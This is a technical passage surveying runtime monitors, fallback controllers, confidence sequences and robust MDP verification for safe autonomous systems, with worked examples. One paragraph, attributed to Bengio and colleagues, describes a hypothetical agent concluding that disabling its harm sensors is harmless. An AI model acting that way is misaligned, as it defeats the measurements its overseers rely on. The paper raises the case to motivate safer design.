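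In a later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery. One covers bad commands and is straightforward, because the fallback replaces the command in time. The other covers deviations in the physics, and it treats the fallback as starting when the violation began, from the last state that fitted the model. A real fallback starts up to a cycle later, from whatever state the deviation has produced. In the tank example, the theorem covers a fallback that closes the valve at a level of 90, but the real one closes it when the tank is already full. The theorem also assumes that the physics follows the model again once the fallback takes over. A designer who wants a guarantee for the real switch therefore still needs the prediction monitor and a justified tolerance.

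### Imperfect sensors and slow drift

The 2018 paper also covers sensors that measure a quantity only to within a known error. The monitor can't compare the true values with the model, so it checks whether any values within that error of the readings would fit. One fit is enough to prevent an alarm, so the controller needs a safety margin that keeps it safe for every possible true value within the error. Mitsch and Platzer assume that the sensors never exceed their stated error.

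A monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. In one example, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft, whose speed is constant in the model. The speed sensor has an error of at most 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. If the readings are 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the monitor accepts every consecutive pair because each differs by only 0.1. But no constant speed could have produced all four readings, since the first and last differ by 0.3.

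To detect this, Mitsch and Platzer keep a running range of possible true values. After the first reading, the speed must be between 0.35 and 0.55. The second reading narrows this to between 0.45 and 0.55, and the third leaves only 0.55. The fourth reading requires a speed of at least 0.65, so no value is left and the monitor raises the alarm.

### An immediate check and a delayed verdict

ModelPlex can reject a model after one reading because its models divide next states into possible and impossible ones. If the model is correct and the sensors meet their specification, ModelPlex never raises an alarm, so the designer doesn't need to choose a false-alarm level. In the robot's MDP, a slip is always possible, so a single slip can't rule out the model, and the betting monitor needs about 223 crossings to detect a waxed floor.

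An immediate check requires a model wide enough to cover all ordinary disturbances. Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors for exact models would probably trigger the fallback rather often, so they add allowances for clock drift, sensor error and imprecise actuators. If the tank's safety proof and monitor both allow for an extra inflow of 10 percent, a pump that always delivers 8 percent too much will never cause an alarm, which is harmless because the proof covers every behaviour within the tolerance. In this respect, ModelPlex resembles set-wide verification with a monitor for behaviour outside the set.

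In *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, Tabatabaeipour and Blanke call the time needed to detect, isolate and recover from a fault a critical factor in safety. With an immediate check, a designer can plan for a detection delay of one cycle. A statistical test has a random delay, which can be very long if the error is small, so the system has to stay recoverable at every step for as long as the test takes, and a recovery region that only allows for a fixed delay is not enough. Even then, the robot on the waxed floor runs twice the expected risk of a collision at each crossing before the alarm, and a fallback cannot undo a collision that has already happened.

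### Keeping a recovery plan ready

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) built a controller that stays in states from which it can recover. They criticise earlier designs for assuming that a fallback, such as handing over to a person, is always safe. For example, a delivery drone that lands whenever its monitor raises an alarm may come down on a busy road.

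Sinha and colleagues consider machines that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. In unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy rain, the estimate can be wrong by any amount, and only simpler measurements such as speed remain reliable. They therefore define a recovery set, a set of safe states within which the machine can remain indefinitely using only the simpler measurements. For the drone, this could be all states in which it has landed away from the road.

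Their design uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At every step, it computes two plans:

- The nominal plan pursues the task, using the position estimate.
- The recovery plan uses only the simpler measurements. It must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever disturbances occur within known limits, and even if the position estimate has an error up to a chosen tolerance.

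Both plans must begin with the same action, so that the machine is still on course for the recovery set after taking it. If the alarm comes at the next step, the machine continues with the previous recovery plan, which doesn't depend on the new and possibly false position estimate. If no alarm comes, the controller can always find another recovery plan, because the rest of the old one still works. Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if a recovery plan exists at the start and the estimation error stays within the tolerance until the alarm.

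In one simulation, a drone had to fly across a road without ever losing the ability to land safely. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a landing place only after its vision failed, came down on the road.

The proof requires an alarm no later than the first error that exceeds the tolerance. The monitor can't observe this error directly. It has only an anomaly score, which should be higher when the camera images are unlike the training images. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm with conformal prediction, a method that turns past examples into error guarantees without assuming a particular probability distribution. They record runs in which the true position is known, and note the anomaly score at the first excessive error of each run that has one. In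 use, the monitor raises an alarm unless the current score is lower than almost all of these recorded scores. If n runs contained such a failure, then

P(missed failure) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + d

where δ is a small number that the designer chooses and d measures how much the failures in deployment differ in distribution from the recorded ones. The probability that the whole run is safe is at least 1 minus the same sum. With 49 recorded failures, δ = 0.08 and no change in conditions, this gives a guarantee of 90 percent.

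This limit applies to missed failures, whereas the α of a betting monitor applies to false alarms. Conformal calibration can limit missed failures because it uses examples of them. It doesn't limit false alarms, and a poor anomaly score will cause many.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, which had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed failures stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms for risk limits as low as 5 percent. With a risk limit of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80 percent of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise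 have failed.

These are good results for so few runs, but the guarantee depends on the calibration data. The runs must be independent and include failures. For a risk limit of 5 percent, the designer needs about 20 recorded failures, and for 0.1 percent about 1,000. With fewer, the monitor has to raise an alarm every time. Collecting that many is feasible in a simulator but much less feasible with a real aircraft. The runs must also resemble deployment, since Sinha and colleagues note that d has no tight bound without further assumptions. They can set d to zero only if the mix of environments stays the same and they collect the data with the same controller. During collection, a supervisor that knows the true position must also trigger the fallback at the first excessive error. Their framework also doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

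### When one action decides everything

Sinha and colleagues assume that a recovery plan exists at the start. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* gives a small example in which none exists. A system starts in a state with two actions. One leads to a good end state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a bad end state, which gives none. The system can never leave either end state. Two models are plausible, and they differ only in which action leads to which end state.

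Suppose a policy picks the first action with probability p. It then reaches the good state with probability p under one model and 1 − p under the other. At least one of these probabilities is at most 1/2, so every policy loses, under at least one of the models, at least half of the long-run reward it would get if it knew the right action.

Here the first observation shows with certainty which model is true, but by then the system is permanently in its end state. If the bad state is a disaster, a test-and-switch designer who takes the first model as nominal can prove that the first action carries no risk under that model, yet under the second model the same action is certain to cause disaster before the monitor has any data. Set-wide verification would show that no policy can guarantee a risk below 1/2. If the system could also wait, set-wide verification would permit only waiting. Waiting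 would reveal nothing about the other two actions, so that information would have to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator or a test where the damage is limited.

The paper assumes, for its own learning policies, that the system can keep returning to the states that matter in the long run. This holds for a robot that can step back from the kerb, but not for one that may fall down a stairwell.

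### The fallback has a world model too

Whether a state is recoverable depends on how the world responds to the fallback. If the designer proved recoverability only under the nominal model, the alarm undermines that proof as well, because it is evidence that the model is wrong.

The car in the earlier example has to brake 27 metres before a wall. Its monitor might raise an alarm because the car slides more than the model predicts. The likely cause is a slippery road, which also makes braking weaker. If the brakes can slow the car by only 2 metres per second squared instead of 8, it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The switching rule was correct under the nominal model, but it fails in exactly the situation the alarm is meant to detect.

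The designer must therefore prove the fallback safe under every model that could have caused the alarm. A betting monitor that rejects the nominal model doesn't identify the right one, so the proof has to cover a set of models whose limits the designer chooses in advance. If braking at 2 metres per second squared is the worst plausible case, the car has to start braking about 102 metres from the wall, or approach at 10 metres per second, which brings the stopping distance back to 25 metres. Test-and-switch thus requires verifying the fallback across the whole set, but this is usually easier than verifying the whole system, because braking is simpler than driving. For the robot at the kerb it is trivial, since waiting there is safe at any slip rate.

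The fallback-safe controller of Sinha and colleagues partly avoids the problem. Its alarm detects failures of the vision network, while its recovery plan relies on a model of the drone's motion and on simpler sensors, so a network failure is no reason to doubt either. But the guarantee requires the motion model to be correct up to bounded disturbances, so it no longer holds if a damaged rotor changes how the drone flies.

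*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex to handle such physical damage. In one example, wheel damage increases the friction of a cart that balances a pendulum. A monitor estimates how far the machine's motion deviates from the nominal model. The fallback takes over if this estimate exceeds a threshold, or if the state is about to leave the safety envelope.

They prove that the fallback keeps the machine within a fixed distance of an ideal path for all deviations within known bounds, even if one failure follows another. They use this distance to compute the envelope. The proof assumes that a minimum time passes between failures and that sensors and actuators don't fail, so it wouldn't cover a car whose brakes have failed.

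*Safe Operation Region Estimation and Certification* treats model errors as part of a game between the controller and two adversaries. One represents external disturbances, and the other represents whatever the model leaves out. A state counts as safe only if the controller can avoid harm even when both adversaries do their worst.

All these methods need limits on how wrong the model can be. If the limits are too narrow, the model's actual error may exceed them, and the proof won't apply. Limits that are too wide may leave no state from which the fallback is provably safe. Wang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for at least one such state to exist.

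## How the set of plausible models is built and shrunk

Limits on how wrong a model can be usually come from data. A credal set built from data must contain the true world with probability at least 1 − β and should shrink as observations arrive. Researchers build such sets by putting an interval around each estimated probability, keeping the theories with enough posterior weight, or discarding every model that an observation contradicts.

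### Intervals around each transition probability

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, learn an MDP by counting. Suppose the system has taken action a in state s on N occasions and reached state s′ on k of them. The estimated transition probability is k/N. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the error of this estimate:

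P(|k/N − p| ≥ c) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nc²)

where p is the true probability. Setting the right-hand side equal to an error rate γ and solving for c gives

c = √(log(2/γ) / (2N))

The interval from k/N − c to k/N + c therefore excludes the true transition probability with probability at most γ. An interval for every transition gives an interval MDP, and the credal set contains every transition function whose probabilities all lie within their intervals.

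The robot's slip rate is the only unknown. If it slips on 10 of 200 crossings and β is 0.01, then c is 0.115 and the interval runs from 0 to 0.165. At a slip rate of 0.165, the probability of a collision in 1,000 crossings is about 0.15, three times the designer's limit. Halving c would take four times as many crossings.

A larger model has many intervals, and if any one of them misses the true value, the true model falls outside the set. The probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. With m uncertain transitions, the designer can therefore keep the total at or below β by giving each interval an error rate of β/m, which makes the half-width c = √(log(2m/β) / (2N)). For 300 transitions and 200 visits to each state and action, c rises from 0.115 to 0.166. The intervals are only 44 percent wider because m appears inside a logarithm.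 Collecting the data is the greater burden, since every state-action pair needs its own 200 visits.

The formula printed in Suilen and colleagues' 2022 paper divides the half-width c, rather than the error rate, by the number of transitions. This can't be what the proof needs, because it would shrink c to 0.0004 in the same example. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018) uses the same inequality to calculate how many samples each state and action needs, and it divides the error rate by the number of possible transitions.

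Hoeffding's inequality also gives wider intervals than necessary for rare events, because it allows for the largest variance that any probability could produce. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count, and for 10 slips in 200 crossings it runs from 0.019 to 0.104. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) builds interval MDPs from Clopper–Pearson intervals. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) instead uses them to bound the probability that a sensor reports a given observation in a given state. It rejects the narrower Wilson interval, which can miss the true probability more often than its stated error rate when samples are small.

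All these intervals assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and that the probabilities stay fixed during the counting. Suilen and colleagues make the first assumption explicitly. Without it, no amount of data can exclude an unseen transition of very small probability. If the second assumption fails, for example because somebody waxes the floor halfway through, the interval describes a mixture of the probabilities before and after the change.

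For changing worlds, Suilen and colleagues propose intervals that carry no such guarantee but adapt faster. Each interval has a minimum and a maximum strength, measured in imaginary past observations, and the update uses the minimum when new data conflict with the interval. Suppose the robot's interval for its slip rate is 0.04 to 0.06, with strengths of 100 and 1,000, and it then slips on 20 of 100 crossings. The new lower end is (100 × 0.04 + 20)/200 = 0.12, and the upper end is 0.13. If the true rate is now 0.20, the interval has moved quickly toward it but still excludes it. In their experiments, this was the only method that found the best policy both before and after a change.

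### Why recomputed intervals eventually fail

An ordinary confidence interval has an error rate of γ at one sample size chosen in advance. A system that recomputes its intervals as data arrive needs all of them to be correct at once. This is the problem of repeated significance tests again. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) find it in most earlier work on learning MDPs with guarantees. They list the 2022 paper by Suilen and colleagues among the works whose correctness proofs are invalidated by this problem.

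With a fixed γ, the half-width c is a fixed multiple of 1/√N. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of an estimated probability exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√N infinitely often, unless the true probability is 0 or 1. So if the system recomputes the interval forever, then with probability 1 the interval will exclude the true probability at some point. Many programs make this problem worse by collecting data until the interval is narrow enough, because when they report a result then depends on the data.

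How soon this matters depends on the interval's slack. For the robot's slips, the Hoeffding half-width is about 7.5 standard deviations of the estimate, so no robot would run long enough for the interval to miss the true value. In large samples, a Clopper–Pearson interval with the same γ extends only about 2.6 standard deviations, and repeated looks soon use up that margin.

One remedy is to fix a schedule of looks and divide the error budget among them as well. For example, an engineer could recompute the interval after 200, 400, 800 crossings and so on, giving look number i a share of 6β/(π²i²). The shares never total more than β, however many looks there are. The tenth look comes after 102,400 crossings, and its Hoeffding half-width is 0.0071, compared with 0.0051 for a single look that uses all of β. All the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − β, so the engineer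 can keep only the slip rates that lie in every interval so far. However, the set can't shrink between looks.

### Keeping theories with enough posterior weight

Interval methods treat each transition separately and need repeated samples of each. Bengio and colleagues instead start from a countable list of complete theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to whole histories, so the next observation may depend on everything that came before. The designer gives each theory i a prior weight P(i). Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability the theory gave to the data, then rescales the results so that the posterior weights add up to 1.

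The danger is that an unlucky run of data could make the true theory, i\*, look implausible. Suppose the next observation is z. The true theory gave it probability p\*(z), and the average forecast of all the theories, weighted by their current posteriors, gave it m(z). Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the truth by p\*(z)/m(z). The inverse posterior, W = 1/P(i\* | data), therefore changes by the opposite factor:

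W(t + 1) = W(t) · m(z)/p\*(z)

Under the true theory, the expected value of this factor is Σ p\*(z) · m(z)/p\*(z), summed over the observations that the theory allows. The p\* terms cancel, which leaves a sum of m(z) that can't exceed 1. So W is not expected to grow, which makes it a supermartingale.

W starts at 1/P(i\*). By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight never falls below δP(i\*).

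The retained set follows from this. Rank the theories by posterior weight, heaviest first, and keep the theory in place n if

P(iₙ | data) ≥ α · [P(i₁ | data) + … + P(iₙ | data)]

This α is a threshold on posterior weight. It is unrelated to the false-alarm level of a monitor, for which the usual letter is also α. The sum in brackets is never more than 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α stays in the set. If α < δP(i\*), the truth stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and so does the harm bound:

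P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory i) among the retained theories

for every moment and every action under consideration. Here δ plays the part of the coverage error β.

Suppose the robot's designer lists four possible slip rates, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with a prior weight of 1/4 each. With δ at 0.01, the threshold must be below 0.0025, so the designer picks 0.002. After 10 slips in 200 crossings, the posterior weights are about 0.036, 0.931, 0.033 and less than 0.00000001. Only the rate of 0.20 falls below the threshold and is removed from the set. The bound on the probability of a collision at the next crossing is then 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The posterior average of that probability would be half as large. After 20 slips in 400 crossings, only the rate of 0.05 is left.

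P(i\*) is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true, so the designer has to assume a lower limit for it. A longer list of theories requires a lower limit. With a million equally weighted theories and δ at 0.01, the threshold must be below 10⁻⁸. If the true slip rate is 0.05, the theory with a rate of 0.10 then survives for about 1,100 crossings instead of about 370.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) needs no lower limit because it compares each theory with its own prior. It proves that the prior weight of the truth divided by its posterior weight is a martingale that starts at 1, so a designer can keep every theory whose posterior is more than β times its prior. The same rule works with probability densities, which allows a continuous range of slip rates. A poor prior makes the set larger but not invalid, as *Uncertainty quantification using martingales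 for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) points out for a related construction.

But no such rule helps if the true theory has a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a theory that starts at zero stays there. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, a bias towards heads and an equally strong bias towards tails. If the biases are 90 percent, three more heads than tails make the odds 729 to 1 in favour of the heads theory, and three more tails than heads reverse them. As the flips continue, heads and tails each repeatedly take arbitrarily large leads, so the posterior repeatedly comes close to certainty about each false theory.

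This guarantee differs from that of an ordinary Bayesian credible region, a set that contains, say, 99 percent of the posterior weight. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, explain that a confidence region limits errors over repeated data sets for a fixed true world, whereas a credible region takes the data as fixed and treats the true world as random. The 99 percent is therefore only as good as the prior. The bound of Bengio and colleagues holds for a fixed true world and depends on the prior only through the weight the prior gives that world.

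Credible regions can be much smaller than Hoeffding regions. In an example from Petrik and Russell, a three-state system has made ten transitions from state 1, with three returning to state 1, two going to state 2 and five going to state 3. Their 90 percent Hoeffding region contains every next-state distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most about 1.05, out of a possible maximum of 2. A verifier using this region would have to consider a probability of up to 0.82 for the return to state 1, which happened in three of the ten transitions.

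Data also can't separate theories that predict the same observations. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ in whether a variable records actual harm or harm reported by the sensors. While the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well. With a low enough threshold, the plausible set very probably contains both, so the harm bound covers both. An agent that picked a single best theory could mistakenly choose the one about reported harm and conclude that disabling the sensors is harmless.

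### Discarding models that an observation contradicts

Some models, like those of ModelPlex, divide next states into possible and impossible ones, so a single observation can refute a model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) use this principle to build a learning system called model update learning. It starts with a finite set of candidate models, each with a safety proof and the two ModelPlex monitors, one for actions and one for changes of state.

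At every step, the system

1. removes each model whose monitor finds the last change of state impossible,
2. finds the actions that are permitted under all the remaining models,
3. lets an ordinary reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards by trial and error, choose one of them.

The second step is the action filter, which lets the learning program improve its performance, even with random trials, because every trial is safe under all the remaining models.

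They prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the initial models is accurate. An accurate model allows everything that really happens, so its monitor never removes it from the set. At each step, the chosen action has therefore passed that model's check, and the model's safety proof covers the next state. The theorem has no β because the accurate model can't be removed by chance.

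Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second. Its full braking power may be 8, 5 or 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25, 40 or 100 metres to stop. While all three models remain plausible, it must start braking at least 100 metres from the wall. If it brakes fully for half a second while still far away, its speed drops by 4, 2.5 or 1 metres per second, depending on which model is right. A drop of 4 rules out the other two models, so the car may then come much closer to the wall.

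Fulton and Platzer also describe an active version that seeks out such tests by sometimes prioritizing actions that would distinguish the remaining models. They prove that the set eventually shrinks to the accurate model if, in every state, each wrong model can be exposed by some action that is safe under all models. This condition is strong because a wrong model that differs from the accurate one only in what happens after a crash can't be refuted safely.

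Fulton and Platzer also require that in every state the system reaches, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models, so that the filter has an action to choose. Their algorithm doesn't ensure this, and adding models makes it harder to satisfy. Suppose a car is standing on a railway crossing. Under one model a train is coming and the car must move forward, while under another a pedestrian has just stepped out in front and it must not. No action is safe under both models, even though each has a safe action of its own. The designer must keep the car out of such states, which is the same problem as staying within a recovery region.

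Fulton and Platzer generate candidate models before deployment by changing a verified model and its proof together. For instance, they add an unknown disturbance to the equations of motion, or turn a fixed obstacle into one that moves in a circle. In a simulated cruise control task, an unknown factor changed the effect of the accelerator from one episode to the next. Over 1,000 training episodes, the learning system had no collisions, avoided 204 crashes compared with an earlier method based on a single model, and earned more reward. The result confirms the theorem in a case where the candidate set was suitable, so it gives no evidence about sets that leave out the true model.

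Removal is permanent, which is a problem when the world changes. In another simulation, a car passes through an intersection and then meets a pedestrian at a crossing. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models between the two tasks. This is safe if every state in which one task can end is a safe starting state for the next.

### A set of models that have passed their tests

Fulton and Platzer's removal rule is a test with a false-alarm probability of zero. The same idea works with tests that can raise false alarms. Each candidate model has its own betting monitor, which starts with a wealth of 1, and a candidate is removed for good when its monitor's wealth reaches 1/β. A true model is removed only if its own monitor raises a false alarm, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most β.

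*SLICE* (2026) states this recipe in general form, and the statistician Herbert Robbins published a version based on likelihood ratios in 1970. Statisticians call the resulting series of sets a confidence sequence. The error budget does not have to be divided among the candidates, even if there are infinitely many, because only one candidate is true and rejecting the others does no harm. The budget must be divided when the system separately tests several parts of the true world, such as the probabilities of 300 transitions.

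Kueffner and colleagues apply the method to transition probabilities. Each candidate slip rate has a monitor that bets using an estimate learned from earlier crossings, as in the test of Fields and colleagues. The surviving rates form an interval, and a computer can find its ends by repeated bisection. The table below compares the methods for 10 slips in 200 crossings and an error rate of 0.01. Its last row uses a monitor that starts with equal weight on all slip rates.

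| Method | Plausible slip rates | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.165 | At one sample size fixed in advance |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.019 to 0.104 | At one sample size fixed in advance |
| Hoeffding with doubling looks | 0 to 0.170 | At every scheduled look |
| Betting monitors | 0.011 to 0.135 | At all times |

The betting monitors give a narrower interval than a single Hoeffding calculation, even though their guarantee is far stronger. In Kueffner and colleagues' experiments on benchmark MDPs, the best method tested candidate values for the probability of reaching a goal instead of estimating each transition probability. Their implementation needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous leading tool. Part of that reduction comes from using each new sample immediately to decide where to sample next.

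A wrong model leaves the set when its monitor detects that it is wrong. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) makes the general point that the set shrinks around the truth faster when the wealth from betting against wrong candidates grows faster. Detection time in single-model monitoring therefore corresponds directly to the time a wrong candidate stays in the set under set-wide verification, and a candidate that is hard to detect may stay for the system's whole life.

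The posterior-based rules fit the same pattern. A theory's prior weight divided by its posterior weight is the wealth of a monitor that bets against that theory using the average forecast of all the theories. Keeping theories whose posterior exceeds β times their prior is therefore the same as keeping those whose monitors have not raised an alarm so far. Hoeffding intervals are also sets of unrejected values, but the test behind them is valid only if it is run once.

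Test-and-switch tests only one candidate, the nominal model. After 10 slips in 200 crossings, the monitor for the nominal slip rate of 0.05 raises no alarm. But a monitor for 0.13 would raise no alarm either, and at that rate the probability of a collision in 1,000 crossings is 0.12. The nominal model's monitor shows only that 0.05 is still plausible, not which other rates are. Set-wide verification uses the same observations to find the worst slip rate that is still plausible.

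Rejecting the true model mainly reduces usefulness in test-and-switch, but it reduces safety in set-wide verification. A designer might therefore accept a 0.05 probability of this error in test-and-switch but want 0.0001 in set-wide verification, even though the test is the same.

These methods work only if the true model is among the candidates. According to *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025), this is the only assumption that the likelihood-ratio method makes about the family of models. It is easy to violate by accident. For example, if the candidate slip rates are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the list leaves out a true rate of 0.043. A designer can fix that by making each candidate a range, such as 0.03 to 0.07, and using bets that are fair for every rate in the range. A structural error, such as a missing state for "wet", is harder to fix because no range of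 constant slip rates contains the true model.

### When every candidate is rejected

If the true model is on the list, it is rejected with probability at most β, so the probability of rejecting every candidate is also at most β. An empty set is therefore strong evidence that the list was incomplete. It works as an alarm with a false-alarm level of β that tests the whole list rather than one nominal model.

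A program without a separate check for having no models left can end up allowing every action. Suppose the car's brakes actually deliver 7 metres per second squared. Half a second of braking reduces its speed by 3.5 metres per second, which contradicts all three models. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm then allows any action that is safe under every remaining model. Since no model remains, every action meets that condition. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which assumes an accurate model, but the car loses all its restrictions just when its designers' assumptions have failed. One extra line of code could send it to a fallback instead.

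Bengio and colleagues' set has the opposite problem. It is never empty, because posterior weights always add up to 1, so some theory always ranks first and the rule keeps it. If the true slip rate is 0.40 but the list contains only 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the weight moves to 0.20, the closest theory. The harm bound then settles at 0.0002 per crossing, half the true probability, and nothing in the posterior reveals the error. Keeping theories by the ratio of posterior to prior doesn't help, because at least one theory always has a posterior at least as high as its prior.

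This happens because these monitors bet only with forecasts from the list. A monitor that can estimate any slip rate can bet on 0.40, even though no theory on the list has that rate. Once it has a good estimate, it needs about 44 crossings to reject even the rate of 0.20. To detect when every theory is wrong, a designer must therefore test the theories against alternatives that are not on the list.

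## Proving safety for every model in the set, and what each architecture costs to compute

Under a credal set, a policy has a whole range of harm probabilities, one for each model in the set. Set-wide verification bounds the largest of them:

H(π) = the maximum of P(harm | M, π) over all models M in the set

The policy π passes if H(π) is at most ε. An interval MDP contains infinitely many models, so a verifier can't check them one at a time. But for many sets of models, it can find the worst case by slightly changing the backward calculation used to prove safety under a nominal model.

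### The robust recursion

In each state, the nominal calculation averages the harm over the next states, using the model's probabilities. The robust calculation uses the most harmful probabilities that the set allows there:

H(k + 1, s) = minₐ maxₚ Σ p(s′) · H(k, s′)

Here p runs over all next-state distributions that the set allows for action a in state s. The starting values and the value of harmful states are the same as in the nominal calculation. Taking the minimum selects the safest action. To check a given policy, the verifier replaces the minimum with the policy's action. The formula is called the robust Bellman recursion, after Richard Bellman, who developed the backward method for ordinary decision problems.

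Every step requires solving an optimisation problem to find the maximum over p. For probability intervals, the survey by Suilen and colleagues gives a quick greedy solution. Suppose a robot on a loading dock is about to move, and the verifier has already calculated the harm from each of the three possible next states.

| Next state | Harm from there | Allowed probability | Estimated probability | Worst-case probability |
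|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge | 0.60 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Off course | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Steady | 0.02 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The verifier first gives every state its lower limit. These add up to 0.66, so a probability of 0.34 remains. The most harmful state, "at the edge", comes first and takes 0.09, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.10. "Off course" has room for another 0.35, so it takes the remaining 0.25 and ends at 0.30. Nothing is left for "steady", which stays at 0.60. The worst-case harm is

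0.10 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.102

compared with 0.061 for the estimated probabilities. No other allowed distribution does worse, because any change would move probability from a more harmful state to a less harmful one. Apart from the usual weighted sum, the method only has to sort the next states by harm.

### What rectangularity buys and distorts

The recursion picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is valid only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for any other. Separate intervals for every transition satisfy this condition, but many real uncertainties don't.

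Suppose a delivery drone flies east to a customer and then back west in a steady wind, which may blow from the east or the west. The battery fails with probability 0.002 on a leg with a headwind and 0.0002 on a leg with a tailwind. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone has a headwind on exactly one leg, so the risk per round trip is about 0.0022. A rectangular set treats the two legs separately, so it also contains a world with a headwind in both directions. That world is the worst case in the set, so the recursion gives a risk of about 0.004 per round trip. Over 100 round trips, the bound is 0.33, while the true worst case is 0.20.

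The larger bound is still valid, because adding models to a set cannot lower its maximum. A designer can therefore always replace a set with a rectangular one that contains it, but the verifier may then reject a policy that is safe under every model the designer considers plausible.

A weaker condition, called s-rectangularity, allows links between different actions in the same state but not between different states. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions that depend on the same unknown probability, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A high value is bad for one action and a low value is bad for the other. If the value can differ between the actions, the guaranteed reward is 55. If it must be the same for both, the agent can guarantee 75 by randomising between them.

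### A fixed world and a changing one

Researchers often describe the maximum in the recursion as the move of an imaginary adversary. The adversary can be fixed, picking one model before the run and keeping it, or changing, in which case it may pick different probabilities from the set at every step.

The difference matters most for policies that learn. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, Julien Grand-Clément (2026) analyses a variant of the earlier example, in which two models disagree about which of two actions is better. In the variant, the system returns to the start after each choice instead of staying in an end state. A policy can pick its first action at random, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on. If each step reduces the weight of later rewards by 10 percent, this policy guarantees 90.5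 percent of the reward it would get if it knew the better action from the start. The best policy that ignores its history guarantees only 50 percent.

Suppose the verifier makes the calculation easier by also including every model in between, in which the first action succeeds with some probability x and the second with probability 1 − x. At x = 0.5, both actions succeed half the time, so there is nothing to learn and no policy can guarantee more than 50 percent. If the verifier makes the calculation easier still by treating the two actions separately, it also includes a world in which both always fail, and the guarantee falls to zero.

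This shows why averaging transition probabilities differs from averaging whole models. Averaging the two whole models is like tossing a coin once before the run to decide which action is right throughout, whereas averaging their transition probabilities is like tossing a new coin on every visit.

The robust recursion covers a changing adversary because it recomputes the worst-case probabilities at every step. If the robot's set contains slip rates from 0.019 to 0.104, the bound also holds on a floor whose slip rate varies within that range. It doesn't hold if waxing the floor raises the rate to 0.20. The nominal proof covers only one fixed model, while a proof that checks a list of models one by one covers any model on the list, as long as that model stays the same for the whole run.

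If the set is fully rectangular, the policy depends only on the current state, and the run has no time limit, an adversary that can change the probabilities during the run can do no more harm than one that must keep them fixed. Garud Iyengar proved this, as Suilen and colleagues explain. When the system returns to a state, the remaining problem is the same as before, so the same probabilities are again the worst. In a run of limited length, the worst probabilities may depend on how many steps remain, so an adversary that can change them can do more harm.

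Like the recursion, the interval monitor of Kurečka and colleagues allows probabilities to change after every step. Its false-alarm guarantee holds for any process whose probabilities stay within the intervals.

### Why other sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even checking a single policy can be NP-hard. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most researchers believe none exists. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the classic puzzle of deciding whether, given some cities and one-way roads, there is a round trip that visits every city exactly once.

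The puzzle becomes a robust MDP if each city is a state with only one action. The set contains all transition probabilities that use only existing roads and for which the probabilities of arriving at each city from all the cities add up to 1. The system earns a reward whenever it is in its home city, so the worst model keeps it away for as long as possible. The arrival condition limits the average time between visits home to at most the number of cities. The worst-case reward reaches the minimum this limit allows only if a round trip through every city exists, so calculating the worst case also solves the puzzle. The arrival condition makes the problem hard because it links the transition probabilities of different states.

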